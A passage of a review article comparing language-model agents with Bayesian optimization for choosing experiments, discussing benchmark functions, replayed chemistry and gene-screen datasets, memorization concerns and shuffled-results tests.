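- representativeness, learning how the variables affect the result

The generation agent receives the weights, which add up to 1, and chooses the next experiment. In the single-agent version, one prompt covers both tasks. The baselines were expected improvement and upper confidence bound. Every method had 30 evaluations on each problem.

The Rosenbrock function came without a description, and both fixed rules clearly beat the agents on it. Its optimum lies in a narrow curved valley, where even a good search improves only slowly. The strategy agent took this slow progress to mean the search was stuck and shifted weight toward exploration, which made the results worse. On a hyperparameter-tuning task, the two-agent system was competitive with the fixed rules and beat them in some runs. On a simulated robot-pushing task, it did better than the single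 agent and came close to the fixed rules.

Llama 3.3 70B is much weaker than current frontier models, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about newer agents. Under this design, a supervisor can read the four weights but not how the generation agent turns them into an experiment.

### Agents recognize disguised functions

To find out how much lenz contributes, Brunzema and colleagues ran Sara again with the surrogate's predictions, diagnostics, scores and proposals hidden. The agent could still record results and write its own code. In several runs, progress suddenly sped up partway through the campaign. The transcripts showed that this happened because the agent had identified the function from the pattern of its values. It identified the function in 4 of 10 runs on Hartmann, 3 of 10 on a constrained version of Hartmann, and all 10 on Ackley.

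Because the optimum had moved, the agent could not enter the textbook answer. But it knew the function's shape and could use that to guide its search, for example by fitting a parabola along each variable. A laboratory's response surface has no textbook formula to recognize, so this kind of success doesn't carry over to real experiments.

Brunzema and colleagues saw no explicit recognition in the full system's transcripts, but an agent could use what it knows about a function without naming it. On the 20-variable Ackley function, the best quarter of GPT-5.5's runs ended with a regret of about 0.0055 or less, compared with about 5.3 or less for the best quarter of Ax's. Recognition would explain such a low regret, but the recognition counts are for the version without the surrogate, so they don't show whether it occurred in these runs.

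*Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff, 2026) measures the effect of disguising a test function by running five standard functions in plain and disguised form. It compares Claude models with a Gaussian process using expected improvement, with 120 evaluations and five seeds. The disguise shuffles the variables, reverses some of them at random, stretches each axis unevenly, and rescales and shifts the function's output.

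On the plain Ackley and Rastrigin functions, Opus 5 reached a regret of exactly zero when it proposed one point at a time. The Gaussian process finished at 3.41 on Ackley. Both functions have their optimum at the center of the search space, so a model that recognizes them can propose that point immediately. In the disguised versions, Opus 5 no longer found the exact optimum and did much worse on the six-variable Hartmann function. The Gaussian process did about equally well with and without the disguise, so the disguise did not simply make the functions harder.

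Opus 5 had lower regret than the Gaussian process on most of the ten tasks. But even with the functions disguised, it could recall something about the shape and optima of the simpler ones, such as Branin with its three minima. So the overall result doesn't establish that Opus 5 is better at searching an unfamiliar function.

The same uncertainty affects *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, which used functions from BBOB, a standard published suite. Its agent ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and could write code but had no ready-made surrogate. The agent scored 0.661. TuRBO, a fixed rule that searches a local region and resizes it according to progress, scored 0.592, and a plain Gaussian-process optimizer scored 0.497. The score is weighted 70% on the average quality of the best result so far throughout the campaign and 30% on the final result, so it rewards a fast start.

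*A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* compared seven recent models on one BBOB task. Only GPT-6 Astra (0.664) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.608) beat the Gaussian-process reference (0.572). A strong agent can therefore beat a simple fixed rule on standard functions without a problem description, but nobody has ruled out that these two models recognized the function.

### Random functions that no model has seen

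A random function avoids the problem because it did not exist when the language model was trained. Brunzema and colleagues drew such functions from a Gaussian process by adding up 1,028 random waves:

$$f(x) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{M}}\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m \cos\left(\theta_m^\top x + \tau_m\right), \qquad M = 1028$$

The heights $w_m$, directions and frequencies $\theta_m$, and offsets $\tau_m$ are random. The agent may know how the method works, but it cannot infer from that where the optimum of a particular draw lies.

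Sara did substantially better with the surrogate than without it on functions of 4 to 16 variables. The advantage was clear at 12 and 16 variables, where the agent without the surrogate had no problem description or familiar function shape to guide it.

These functions are very hard to search. Each variable runs from 0 to 1, and the kernel's length scale is 0.2. If two experiments differ by 0.1 in every variable, the correlation between their results is

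$$\exp\left(-\frac{d \times 0.1^2}{2 \times 0.2^2}\right)$$

which is 0.61 for four variables but only 0.14 for 16. With 16 variables, each result therefore provides information about only a small neighborhood. In a laboratory, some variables may matter little, which would make the search easier.

The test also suits a Gaussian process because the functions are drawn from one. Laboratory results may break the model's assumptions, for instance by jumping when a material changes phase. The comparison is between two versions of Sara, so it shows that a surrogate helps an agent search, but not that the agent chooses better than the surrogate's own acquisition rule would.

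Without the surrogate, Sara often improvised something similar. It spread out its first experiments, changed one variable at a time, or fitted simple curves near the best point. On the constrained Hartmann function, it once wrote a complete Gaussian process and Bayesian optimization loop in Python without any scientific software. Sara's results without the surrogate varied much more from seed to seed than those of the full system, which matters to a laboratory that can run only one campaign.

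### Results with a description

Brunzema and colleagues gave Sara, LLAMBO and Centaur a description for two kinds of problem. The first was LCBench, a benchmark in which a surrogate stands in for training a neural network with seven hyperparameters. The description explained the type of network and what each hyperparameter does, but did not name the dataset. Each campaign lasted 80 experiments.

The other kind consisted of four formulas imitating well-known chemical reactions. Each had six variables: temperature, pressure, amount of catalyst, reaction time, pH and the share of water in the solvent. Campaigns lasted 40 experiments. The table gives the median final regret, in percentage points of yield or accuracy.

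| Task | Ax | LLAMBO | Centaur | Sara, Opus 4.8 | Sara, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki–Miyaura reaction | 1.31 | 38.61 | 20.47 | 0.46 | **0.34** |
| Mizoroki–Heck reaction | 2.25 | 24.58 | 39.04 | 0.73 | **0.20** |
| Buchwald–Hartwig reaction | 7.43 | 38.78 | 66.87 | 0.34 | **0.16** |
| Grignard reaction | 7.01 | 36.63 | 22.52 | 1.83 | **0.07** |
| Tuning, Airlines dataset | 1.30 | 1.21 | 2.78 | 1.21 | **1.00** |
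| Tuning, Covertype dataset | 3.63 | **3.38** | 9.36 | 3.50 | 3.41 |
| Tuning, Dionis dataset | 3.01 | 4.95 | 15.57 | 2.60 | **2.42** |

On the tuning tasks, Sara and LLAMBO started well because they tried sensible settings immediately. Ax needed several experiments to find the same region, but then nearly caught up. Sara with Opus 4.8 finished 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points ahead of Ax.

The difference was larger on the reactions. The best possible yield in the Buchwald–Hartwig formula is 92%. After 40 experiments, the median run had found a yield of about 85% with Ax, 53% with LLAMBO, and almost 92% with Sara using Opus 4.8. The middle half of runs ended with a regret between 5.2 and 18.2 for Ax and between 0.2 and 1.6 for Sara, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference between the two.

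### How the reaction formulas favor the description

The size of Sara's lead depends on how Brunzema and colleagues wrote the formulas. Each one multiplies the maximum yield by seven factors:

$$y = y_{\max} \cdot f_T \cdot f_P \cdot f_c \cdot f_t \cdot f_{\mathrm{pH}} \cdot f_w \cdot f_{\mathrm{int}}$$

The first six factors depend on one variable each, in the order listed above. The seventh makes the ideal amount of water depend on temperature. Every factor equals 1 at the optimum and falls toward zero away from it. If all seven are at 0.5, the yield is less than 1% of the maximum. A good first guess therefore helps a lot, because a selector that starts in the wrong region gets yields close to zero and learns little from them. On Buchwald–Hartwig, the best of Sobol's 40 points had a median yield of about 11%.

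The description makes a good first guess easy. For Buchwald–Hartwig, it mentions a palladium catalyst, "anhydrous conditions" and a strong base, and the formula's optimum is at 3% water and a pH of 11.5. The Grignard description mentions anhydrous ether, and the optimum has no water. For Suzuki–Miyaura, the description gives a mixture of water and an organic solvent with a mild base, and the optimum is at 45% water and a pH of 9.5. Chemistry texts in the language model's training data also report that Grignard reactions usually run cold and Heck reactions hot, and the formulas place the optima at 5 °C for Grignard and 120 °C for Heck.

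Brunzema and colleagues deliberately gave the description "enough chemical information to identify the favorable operating regime", without giving the numbers. They wrote both the description and the formula from the same general picture of each reaction, so the description was unlikely to mislead. But laboratories often study a reaction because nobody knows how it will behave, and a typical recipe may then point to the wrong region.

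The optima also lie at round numbers. The Buchwald–Hartwig optimum is at 100 °C, 1.5 bar, 1.5% catalyst, 180 minutes, a pH of 11.5 and 3% water. Language models tend to propose round numbers, so they can hit such an optimum exactly, which a numerical optimizer would rarely do. On the Grignard formula, about a quarter of GPT-5.5's runs ended with a regret of 0.0000.

Because only temperature and water interact, an agent can also improve the yield by adjusting one variable at a time. This probably explains why Sara reached similar yields without the surrogate. On two of the reaction and tuning tasks, it converged even faster without the surrogate. The result on these reactions therefore doesn't show that combining a language model with a Bayesian backend helps, even though the full system outperformed LLAMBO.

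*A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* offers a small check on this explanation, because it gave its agent a tool that proposes experiments from a Gaussian process. The tool raised the agent's score only from 0.629 to 0.643 on a BBOB function whose variables act separately, but from 0.447 to 0.553 on one whose variables interact. The plain Gaussian-process optimizer scored 0.506 on the second function, better than the agent without the tool. Each of these results comes from a single function, and the tool did not help on average over all eight tasks.

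### Where the advantage comes from

When Brunzema and colleagues ran Sara on the same tasks without the description, it improved at about the same rate as Ax. So Sara's lead over Ax comes from the description, not from better searching. Its tool use on Buchwald–Hartwig helps explain how. With the description, Sara soon requested proposals from lenz within a region it chose, and later proposals close to the best result. Without the description, it kept requesting proposals from the whole space for much longer.

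A chemist can make the same choice of region before a campaign. After reading that a reaction is anhydrous, the chemist could limit the water to between 0 and 10% and then let Ax choose every experiment. Brunzema and colleagues ran Ax with its default settings and without such limits, so their comparison doesn't show how much of Sara's lead would remain if Ax had them.

Supplying this knowledge doesn't seem to require a very capable language model. On the tuning and reaction tasks, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Haiku 4.5 performed similarly. Haiku fell behind on the 10-variable Ackley function, where the agent had to use lenz skillfully. The amount of reasoning also made little difference. On the Heck reaction, Opus 4.8 started better with extended reasoning off, perhaps because further reasoning moved it away from a correct first guess. GPT-5.5 did better than Opus 4.8 on most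 tasks with a description, but it processed 1.5 to 2 times as much text.

*A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* found a similar effect on six more realistic tasks in hyperparameter tuning, database tuning and chip layout. Its agent averaged 0.465 with the names of the task and its variables hidden, and 0.595 with them restored. The plain Gaussian-process optimizer averaged 0.432, so about four-fifths of the agent's lead depended on knowing what the variables meant. Adding detailed domain knowledge helped on some tasks and hurt on others, lowering the average to 0.569.

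A further test varied the accuracy of the information, using three unnamed functions of 12 variables, only four of which mattered. The agent scored 0.685 with no hint and 0.872 when it knew which four mattered and roughly what the surface looked like around them. A hint that described the surface correctly but named the wrong variables removed the whole benefit, and the agent scored 0.682.

In another comparison, the agent chose the experiments during a warm-up period and TuRBO chose the rest. This scored 0.570, about the same as when the agent continued to the end (0.569) and well above TuRBO alone (0.475). A laboratory worried about dangerous choices would still have to check the agent's warm-up experiments before running them.

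## Replayed chemistry data: language models against Bayesian optimization

The reaction formulas of Brunzema and colleagues were written to have smooth peaks at round numbers, and real reactions may be less regular. Several groups have therefore tested selectors on recorded chemistry data, where every result is a laboratory measurement.

### Reactions measured in advance

The data come from high-throughput experimentation, in which robots run hundreds or thousands of very small reactions in parallel. When chemists measure every combination of a few starting materials, ligands, bases and solvents, the results fill a complete table. In *CARE*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) replay such tables much as HPO-B replays tuning results. The selector starts with five results, and each further result stays hidden until the selector chooses that combination. It therefore makes decisions in the same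 order as in a laboratory, but at almost no cost. In *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025) ran 25 methods on six datasets, with 20 campaigns per method on each dataset and 20 experiments per campaign. At $100 each, these 60,000 experiments would cost $6 million in a laboratory.

The drawback of replaying completed experiments is that their results are often published, so a language model may have been trained on them. A selector also can't propose anything outside the table, which includes only the ligands and solvents that chemists had already judged worth including.

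### Language models against six Bayesian optimizers

The study by MacKnight and colleagues is the strongest published case for letting a language model choose experiments directly. It tests 18 configurations of 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with several models run at two reasoning settings. The newest models are Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. Each model received the variables, their permitted values, the goal and the full history. It had to analyze the trends, state a hypothesis and give its reasons before naming the next experiment.

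The competing optimizers used a Gaussian process and one of three acquisition functions: expected improvement, upper confidence bound, or probability of improvement, which is the chance that a candidate beats the best result so far by any amount. Each came in two versions, with and without molecular descriptors. Without descriptors, the kernel usually just counts how many variables differ between two experiments, so any two different ligands are equally dissimilar. The other version describes each option by up to 10 computed molecular properties, so a result with one ligand also provides information about similar ligands. Every Bayesian campaign began with one random experiment.

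The table gives the median of the best result found. Ranges run from the worst variant to the best. The figures are percentages of yield or conversion, except for Chan–Lam, which has a combined score.

| Dataset (combinations) | Random | Bayesian, no descriptors | Bayesian, descriptors | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki, conversion (960) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.2 to 100 |
| Suzuki, yield (3,696) | 94.2 | 95.7 to 96.2 | 90.1 to 91.5 | 92.8 to 97.0 |
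| Amide coupling (648) | 91.0 | 88.5 to 92.8 | 92.0 to 92.7 | 92.7 to 98.8 |
| Reductive amination (768) | 99.0 | 72.5 to 76.0 | 99.5 to 100 | 97.0 to 100 |
| Buchwald–Hartwig (4,608) | 84.0 | 80.5 to 89.4 | 75.0 to 76.0 | 81.0 to 98.9 |
| Chan–Lam (1,920) | 58.4 | 64.1 to 73.3 | 74.9 | 40.6 to 69.0 |

The language models' clearest win is on Buchwald–Hartwig, where 11 of the 18 configurations beat the best Bayesian variant. MacKnight and colleagues report that the Anthropic and OpenAI models significantly outperformed Bayesian optimization on this dataset and on reductive amination, with p below 0.001 and a Cliff's delta above 0.5. Cliff's delta compares the final results $X$ and $Y$ of two randomly chosen campaigns, one from each method:

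$$\delta = P(X > Y) - P(X < Y)$$

Without ties, a delta of 0.5 means that the first method wins 75% of such comparisons.

GPT-5 reached only 83.0% on the Buchwald–Hartwig dataset, slightly below random selection, while OpenAI's older o3 reached 98.0% at its higher reasoning setting. MacKnight and colleagues found that neither size nor release date explained differences like this between models.

Random selection reaches 100% on the first Suzuki dataset, so that dataset can't distinguish between good methods. The random column can also be used to estimate how common good results are in each dataset. The best of 20 random draws falls in the top fraction $p$ of a dataset half the time when $(1-p)^{20} = 1/2$, which gives $p \approx 3.4\%$. So on reductive amination, roughly 26 of the 768 combinations give a conversion of 99% or more. On Buchwald–Hartwig, the top 3.4% begins at about 84%, which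 leaves far more room for a good selector to do better than random selection.

### A baseline that loses to random selection

Surprisingly, the three Bayesian optimizer variants without descriptors finished at least 23 points below random selection on reductive amination. The three with descriptors finished about level with the best language models. The language models' large win on this dataset is therefore only over optimizers that represent molecules without descriptors.

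The pattern reversed on the Buchwald–Hartwig data, where all three variants with descriptors did significantly worse than random selection. Only upper confidence bound without descriptors had a higher median than random selection, and the difference was not statistically significant.

An optimizer that lacks chemical knowledge should, on average, do no worse than random selection. If it does much worse, its surrogate is probably steering it toward poor experiments. Starting from a single experiment may be part of the reason, since the surrogate then has almost no data and can settle early on one region. Ax starts with five experiments, and the dye campaigns of Qin and colleagues started with 12. Replaying these six tables with a better start would be easy, and until someone does, the size of the language models' lead over a well-configured fixed rule is unknown.

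MacKnight and colleagues count the inconsistency in the language models' favor, because choosing descriptors takes expertise, no choice worked on every dataset, and a language model doesn't need descriptors. Their point is fair, since a laboratory has to choose descriptors before it has any data. However, it can use more than one representation. The default policy in CARE ranks the candidates with several numerical methods and combines the ranks, without a language model.

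### Choosing an easier product

Most of these datasets also let the selector choose what to make. The amide table includes three acids and three amines, so its 648 combinations make nine products. The reductive amination table has 16 substrates. A selector can score well by finding the substrate that reacts most easily, and general chemical knowledge is very useful for that. But a laboratory that needs one particular product can't switch to an easier substrate that makes something else.

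The Suzuki yield dataset is the exception because every combination of reactants makes the same product. Its four electrophiles differ only in their leaving groups, and its three nucleophiles are likewise variants of one molecule. Optimizing the yield of a single product is closer to the problem a process chemist faces. The Bayesian variants without descriptors reached 95.7% to 96.2%, and the best language models reached 97.0%. This near-tie is only weak evidence that the language models' advantage comes from choosing products, because random selection reached 94.2% and left little to gain. A stronger test would replay the Buchwald–Hartwig table one product at a time.

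### Could the models have read the answers?

The Buchwald–Hartwig data appeared in *Science* in 2018, and other researchers have reused them as a benchmark, so a language model could have learned from its training text which combinations gave high yields. MacKnight and colleagues answer this objection with the amide dataset, which they consider too recent to be in the models' training data. On that dataset, 16 of the 18 configurations reached a median of 98.8%, compared with 92.8% for the best Bayesian variant.

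The reply is reasonable but not conclusive. The amide data come from a preprint with a 2024 identifier, so the newest models could have seen it. But GPT-5, one of the newest, had the lowest score of the 18, which would be odd if memorization explained the results. Amide coupling is also one of the most studied reactions in medicinal chemistry, so a model could do well from general knowledge alone.

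The distinction matters because general knowledge of amide coupling, unlike a memorized table, can help with a new reaction. Hiding the chemical names would remove both, so it could not separate their effects. Separating them requires tests on unpublished measurements. MacKnight and colleagues call for tests in real campaigns where nobody knows the optimum.

### Two goals and conflicting measurements

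Chan–Lam is the only dataset on which Bayesian optimization clearly won. The goal is to raise the yield of a desired product and lower that of a by-product. The optimizers used Chimera, a method that prioritizes the desired yield and then reduces the by-product among the candidates that still look promising. All three optimizer variants with descriptors reached 74.9. The best language-model configuration reached 69.0, and nine of the 18 such configurations did worse than random selection.

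This dataset has about three measurements for each combination, and the score uses the lowest. When MacKnight and colleagues used the average instead, some language models matched Bayesian optimization, and when they used the highest, several beat it. They suggest that the models give too much weight to a single good measurement and too little to repeats that contradict it. A Gaussian process handles repeats better because it treats the spread among them as noise. A laboratory that wants a reliable process has good reason to prefer scoring by the lowest measurement.

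Several models improved under the strict score when their prompt included the complete paper behind the Chan–Lam dataset, and Gemini 2.5 Flash then did better than Bayesian optimization. The paper's title includes the phrase "Discovery of Optimal Conditions", so the prompt probably contained most of the answer, which a laboratory working on a new reaction would not have.

### What entropy says about exploration

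MacKnight and colleagues also measured how widely each method searched. Suppose variable $i$ has $n_i$ options, and a campaign chooses option $j$ in a fraction $P_{ij}$ of its experiments. The normalized Shannon entropy for that variable is

$$H_i = -\frac{\sum_j P_{ij} \log_2 P_{ij}}{\log_2 n_i}$$

and the campaign's score is the average over all variables. With three bases, a campaign that uses the same one in all 20 experiments scores 0 for that variable. If it uses them 10, 5 and 5 times, the sum is 1.5 bits, and dividing by $\log_2 3 = 1.585$ gives 0.95.

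The language models generally had higher entropy than the Bayesian optimizers. MacKnight and colleagues conclude that pretrained knowledge lets a model explore broadly and still find good results, and that this "can effectively bypass exploration-exploitation paradigms". Entropy can't support such a strong claim. It depends only on how often each option was chosen, not on the results or the order of the choices, so random selection also scores high. It is also calculated separately for each variable. With four ligands and four bases, a campaign that pairs each ligand with a different base can score a perfect 1 on both variables while testing only four of the 16 pairs.

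The Bayesian optimizers' low entropy may only mean that they were stuck, especially where they lost to random selection. It also depends partly on settings, since a larger $\beta$ in the upper confidence bound would spread the experiments more widely. A simpler explanation for the language models' results is that they use prior knowledge to exclude hopeless options and vary the rest. MacKnight and colleagues come close to this view in describing the models as applying knowledge more than optimizing. If so, a fixed rule could use the same knowledge in the form of a shortlist.

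### Repeated suggestions and continuous variables

The prompt told the language models never to repeat an experiment, but nothing enforced this, and some models often repeated experiments anyway. Those models tended to settle early on mediocre conditions and finish badly. Suggestions outside the dataset also used up the budget. The Bayesian optimizers had an advantage because they score only untried combinations from the dataset, so they can make neither mistake. A few lines of code could reject repeats and invalid suggestions, so the weaker language models would probably do better in a carefully built system.

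The comparison also favors the language models because every variable is a choice from a short list, and MacKnight and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian optimization often struggles with such problems. None of the six datasets has a truly continuous variable, such as temperature or reaction time, where a Gaussian process is most useful.

The researchers therefore recommend a language model for well-studied types of reaction with many categorical options, few good combinations and a small budget. They recommend Bayesian optimization for continuous variables and unfamiliar chemistry. They also suggest it for problems with several goals, but note that their evidence for this comes from only one dataset. Cost hardly affects the choice, since a campaign of 20 experiments cost about $0.16 with o3 and $2.14 with Claude Opus 4, far less than the chemistry itself. Anthropic provided free access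 to its models for the work, and two of the researchers, MacKnight and Gomes, founded a consultancy that evaluates AI models for science.

### The Reasoning BO claim

*Reasoning BO* (Yang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger advantage. Its abstract gives a yield of 60.7% for the system on a direct arylation reaction, compared with 25.2% for traditional Bayesian optimization. In this system, a language model chooses the starting experiments. In each later round, a Gaussian process with a version of LogEI proposes five candidates and the language model picks three. The system also stores notes from the model's earlier reasoning and retrieves them when they seem relevant.

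The detailed results don't match the abstract. The table of results gives these early and final yields, with the final ones taken from the text:

| Method | First-round yield | Final yield |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning BO | 60.07% | 94.39% |
| Bayesian optimization alone | 43.62% | 76.60% |
| CMA-ES | 25.20% | not stated |

The 25.2% in the abstract is the first-round result of CMA-ES, which isn't Bayesian optimization. The 60.7% looks like 60.07% with two digits swapped. Another passage gives different first-round yields, 66.08% for Reasoning BO and 21.62% for Bayesian optimization alone. Whichever figures are correct, a first-round comparison mostly measures the quality of the starting experiments. The final yields are more informative. They differ by about 18 percentage points, half the difference in the abstract.

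Even that gap depends on how good the baseline is. Yang and colleagues also tested the Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, with the same four variables as MacKnight and colleagues. Their Bayesian optimizer reached an average of 84.7% with a limit of 30 experiments, while random selection in MacKnight and colleagues' study reached a median of about 84% after 20. An average isn't strictly comparable with a median, but a baseline is weak if it does only about as well as random selection when allowed 10 more experiments. Reasoning BO reached 95.1%, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded that when they chose all 20 experiments themselves.

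Yang and colleagues took some precautions to keep the language model from relying on memorized data. After the first round, the model can only pick from the optimizer's candidates, and its prompt forbids it to use remembered results. But it proposes the starting experiments itself, where recalled results would help most, and nobody can verify that it follows the prompt.

In the most useful comparison, the language model chose only the starting experiments, and ordinary Bayesian optimization chose the rest. This worked better than ordinary Bayesian optimization throughout, so at least part of the gain comes from the model's starting choices. The full system did better still on the chemistry tasks, so the model's later choices also seem to help.

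### Evidence since 2025

MacKnight and colleagues released their software as Iron Mind, a website where users can run the same replayed campaigns by hand, with a Bayesian optimizer or with a language model, and publish the results on a leaderboard. Nobody seems to have repeated their study with 2026 models, so the comparison is based on models more than a year old. A newer benchmark, *RxnOptBench* (2026), tests language models on choosing reaction conditions.

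Iron Mind also records how human chemists choose, and there is little published data on how they compare with language models or Bayesian optimization. In one sample campaign, on a small table of 96 combinations, a chemist's prior knowledge at first kept him among mediocre options. His first four choices used familiar reagents and yielded 40% to 60%. He then tried a type of base he had never encountered, to find out how it behaved, and got a yield of 100%.

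CARE, a system described in a 2026 study by Liu, Kong and colleagues, gives the language model a smaller role. The model writes a short program that scores all untried combinations, and the software checks that the program works before using it. A fixed procedure then chooses between a candidate derived from the program and the default from the combined numerical rankings. Over 30 repeats on each of eight reaction tasks, with 15 experiments per campaign, CARE had lower average regret than the Bayesian optimizers in the comparison. On the two tasks with a full set of controls, it also did significantly better than its own numerical default, so the language model contributed to the improvement. Letting the program choose directly, which was tested on three tasks, gave worse results than the complete system.

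## Shuffled-results tests: do language models learn from the experiments?

The language models that MacKnight and colleagues tested often beat Bayesian optimization on recorded reactions, but a model can reach a good final yield either by learning from its experiments or by relying on prior knowledge. A shuffled-results test can distinguish the two by showing the agent each past experiment with another experiment's outcome. If catalysts A, B and C gave yields of 80%, 20% and 15%, the agent might see 15%, 80% and 20%. An agent that learns from its results would then pursue catalyst B and score worse on the true outcomes. If an agent's score doesn't fall, its choices probably came from prior knowledge.

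### BioDiscoveryAgent

*BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced the agent that became the main subject of this test. The agent chooses genes for CRISPR screens, which switch off genes one at a time and measure the effect on cells. Humans have about 19,000 protein-coding genes, of which a handful to a few thousand may be hits. In each round, the language model reads the aim of the screen and all earlier results, then writes a reflection, a research plan and a list of genes to test.

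Roohani and colleagues replayed six screens, usually with five rounds of 128 genes. They compared the agent with baselines that each combined a small neural network with one of seven acquisition functions. They report that the agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 21% more hits on average than the best baseline for each screen, and 46% more when they counted only non-essential genes. Cells need essential genes to survive, so these genes tend to be hits in any screen and are easier to guess.

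Most of the 21% lead comes from one unpublished screen on engineered immune cells called CAR-T cells. The agent found 13.0% of all hits in that screen, and the best baseline found 6.9%. On the other five screens, the agent's average lead was only about 4%, calculated from the published hit rates. The language model can't have memorized unpublished data, so its success with CAR-T cells must come from general biology, the results, or both.

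Roohani and colleagues tested whether their agent learns from results by running it on one screen for 30 rounds of 32 genes. One version received the goal and the results, another only the goal, and a third only the results. The version with both did best. The goal-only version started ahead of the results-only version but fell behind it in later rounds. An agent that doesn't know the goal has little to go on except the results, so the results-only version's later lead is evidence of learning, although it comes from a single screen.

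### Five gene screens with shuffled results

Gupta and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with the shuffled-results test. They used four gene datasets from the BioDiscoveryAgent study and a variant of one of those. IL2 and IFNG record the production of two immune signals. The table gives the average number of hits after five rounds of 128 genes.

| Selector | IL2 | IFNG | Carnevale | Sanchez | Sanchez Down | Total |
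|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, true results | 59.4 | 78.8 | 43.8 | 31.6 | 51.8 | 265.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shuffled | 57.6 | 79.4 | 42.0 | 33.8 | 57.6 | 270.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, true results | 39.4 | 44.0 | 32.4 | 23.2 | 43.6 | 182.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled | 37.0 | 51.0 | 31.6 | 30.8 | 45.0 | 195.4 |
| Qwen2 7B, true results | 33.2 | 26.2 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 26.0 | 139.0 |
| Qwen2 7B, shuffled | 29.0 | 32.4 | 29.0 | 24.2 | 35.4 | 150.0 |
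| Random selection | 23.8 | 26.0 | 35.0 | 32.2 | 34.6 | 151.6 |

All three models found slightly more hits in total with shuffled results. The Claude agent clearly beat random selection on IL2 and IFNG, but it did equally well with shuffled results, so its advantage there came from prior knowledge.

Each figure is an average of only five runs. If the counts vary from run to run about as much as random draws do, the difference between the two Claude totals has a standard error of about 10 hits. A benefit above roughly 6% is then unlikely, but the test can't rule out a smaller one. On IL2 alone, it could miss a benefit of up to about 10 hits, or a sixth of the total.

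The Claude agent also performed worse than in the original study. Roohani and colleagues reported a hit rate that corresponds to about 61 hits on the Sanchez dataset, but in the repeat the agent found 31.6, no better than random selection. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model may have changed since the original study. Whatever the reason, their test can't show whether the original agent learned from results on this dataset.

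Gupta and colleagues ran the shuffled-results test only on genes. They left BioDiscoveryAgent out of their three molecular tasks because it can propose molecules that aren't in the dataset. They also didn't shuffle the results for Claude 4 Sonnet, the strongest model in their later comparisons. They limit the conclusion to open-source models in the conference abstract but extend it to closed-source models in the preprint's abstract. The evidence for closed-source models is the two Claude 3.5 Sonnet rows in the table.

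Roohani and colleagues' test isn't directly comparable, because its agent had 29 chances to use earlier results, compared with four here. With large batches, an agent chooses most of its experiments before it has learned much.

### What the classical comparison rests on

Gupta and colleagues also state that classical methods "consistently outperform LLM agents". They tested two such methods, both fixed rules. One is a Gaussian process. The other, Linear UCB, is an upper-confidence-bound rule that assumes a linear relationship between a gene's description and its outcome:

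$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \hat{w}^\top x + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top A^{-1} x}, \qquad A = \lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$$

Here $x$ is the gene's embedding, a list of numbers that places similar genes close together, and $\hat{w}$ holds the weights fitted to the results so far. The square-root term measures the uncertainty, and $\alpha$ corresponds to $\beta$ in the earlier upper-confidence-bound formula.

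The first comparison used embeddings from the same small language models that ran the agents. A later comparison apparently used Achilles embeddings, which summarize how cancer cells respond when each gene is switched off. The table shows hits for both comparisons, alongside the Claude-based agents. Linear UCB's score in the first comparison is the better of its scores with the two sets of embeddings.

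| Selector | IL2 | IFNG | Carnevale | Sanchez | Sanchez Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, first comparison | 147.8 | 23 | 22.2 | 27.6 | 30 |
| Linear UCB, first comparison | 93 | 74 | 38 | 39 | 42 |
| Agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.4 | 78.8 | 43.8 | 31.6 | 51.8 |
| Gaussian process, later comparison | 139 | 24 | 20.4 | 24.6 | 33 |
| Linear UCB, later comparison | 110 | 98 | 51 | 75 | 87 |
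| Agent with gene search, Claude 4 Sonnet | 65.2 | 83.6 | 38.6 | 45.8 | 60 |

The Gaussian process is excellent on IL2 but worse than random selection on the other four datasets. The poor results may be due to a kernel that is unsuitable for its embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Its five counts in the first comparison are also identical for the Llama and Qwen embeddings. This is so unlikely to happen by chance that one set may have been copied by mistake.

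The first comparison supports the claim only against agents built on Llama and Qwen, and even there the winning method varies by dataset. The agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet beats both classical methods on IFNG, Carnevale and Sanchez Down.

The main evidence for the claim is therefore Linear UCB's performance in the later comparison, where it beats the Claude 4 Sonnet agent on all five datasets. It also beats the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent with gene-search tools on the four datasets for which Roohani and colleagues published scores. Linear UCB found 421 hits across the five datasets, compared with about 152 for random selection, so the experimental results contain information that could have helped the agents.

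### Searching near known hits

In response, Gupta and colleagues designed LLM-guided nearest neighbor sampling (LLMNN), which asks the language model for five genes instead of 128. Each round has these steps:

1. The language model reads the aim and the results so far, and names five genes as centers.
2. The software finds the untested genes whose embeddings are closest to each center and divides the batch equally among the five groups.
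3. The laboratory, or here the dataset, supplies the outcomes, and the software adds them to the next prompt.

For molecules, the centers are chemical structures. The goal in the molecular tasks is to find the top tenth of candidates by ionization energy, solubility in water, or the energy released or absorbed when a molecule dissolves in water. The last two have only 1,128 and 642 candidates, so their batches were 64 and 32 instead of 128. The table gives hits for the LLMNN version in which Claude 4 Sonnet names the centers without explaining its choice, and for a version with random centers.

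| Dataset (hits available) | Linear UCB | LLMNN, Claude 4 Sonnet | Random centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 (654) | 110 | **179.4** | 76 |
| IFNG (920) | **98** | 95.2 | 53.6 |
| Carnevale (943) | 51 | **68.2** | 44.6 |
| Sanchez (924) | **75** | 63.6 | 36.8 |
| Sanchez Down (924) | **87** | 47.2 | 29.4 |
| Ionization energy (1,156) | **283** | 173.3 | 83.2 |
| Water solubility (112) | **76** | 60.6 | 24 |
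| Hydration energy (64) | 39 | **43.6** | 16 |

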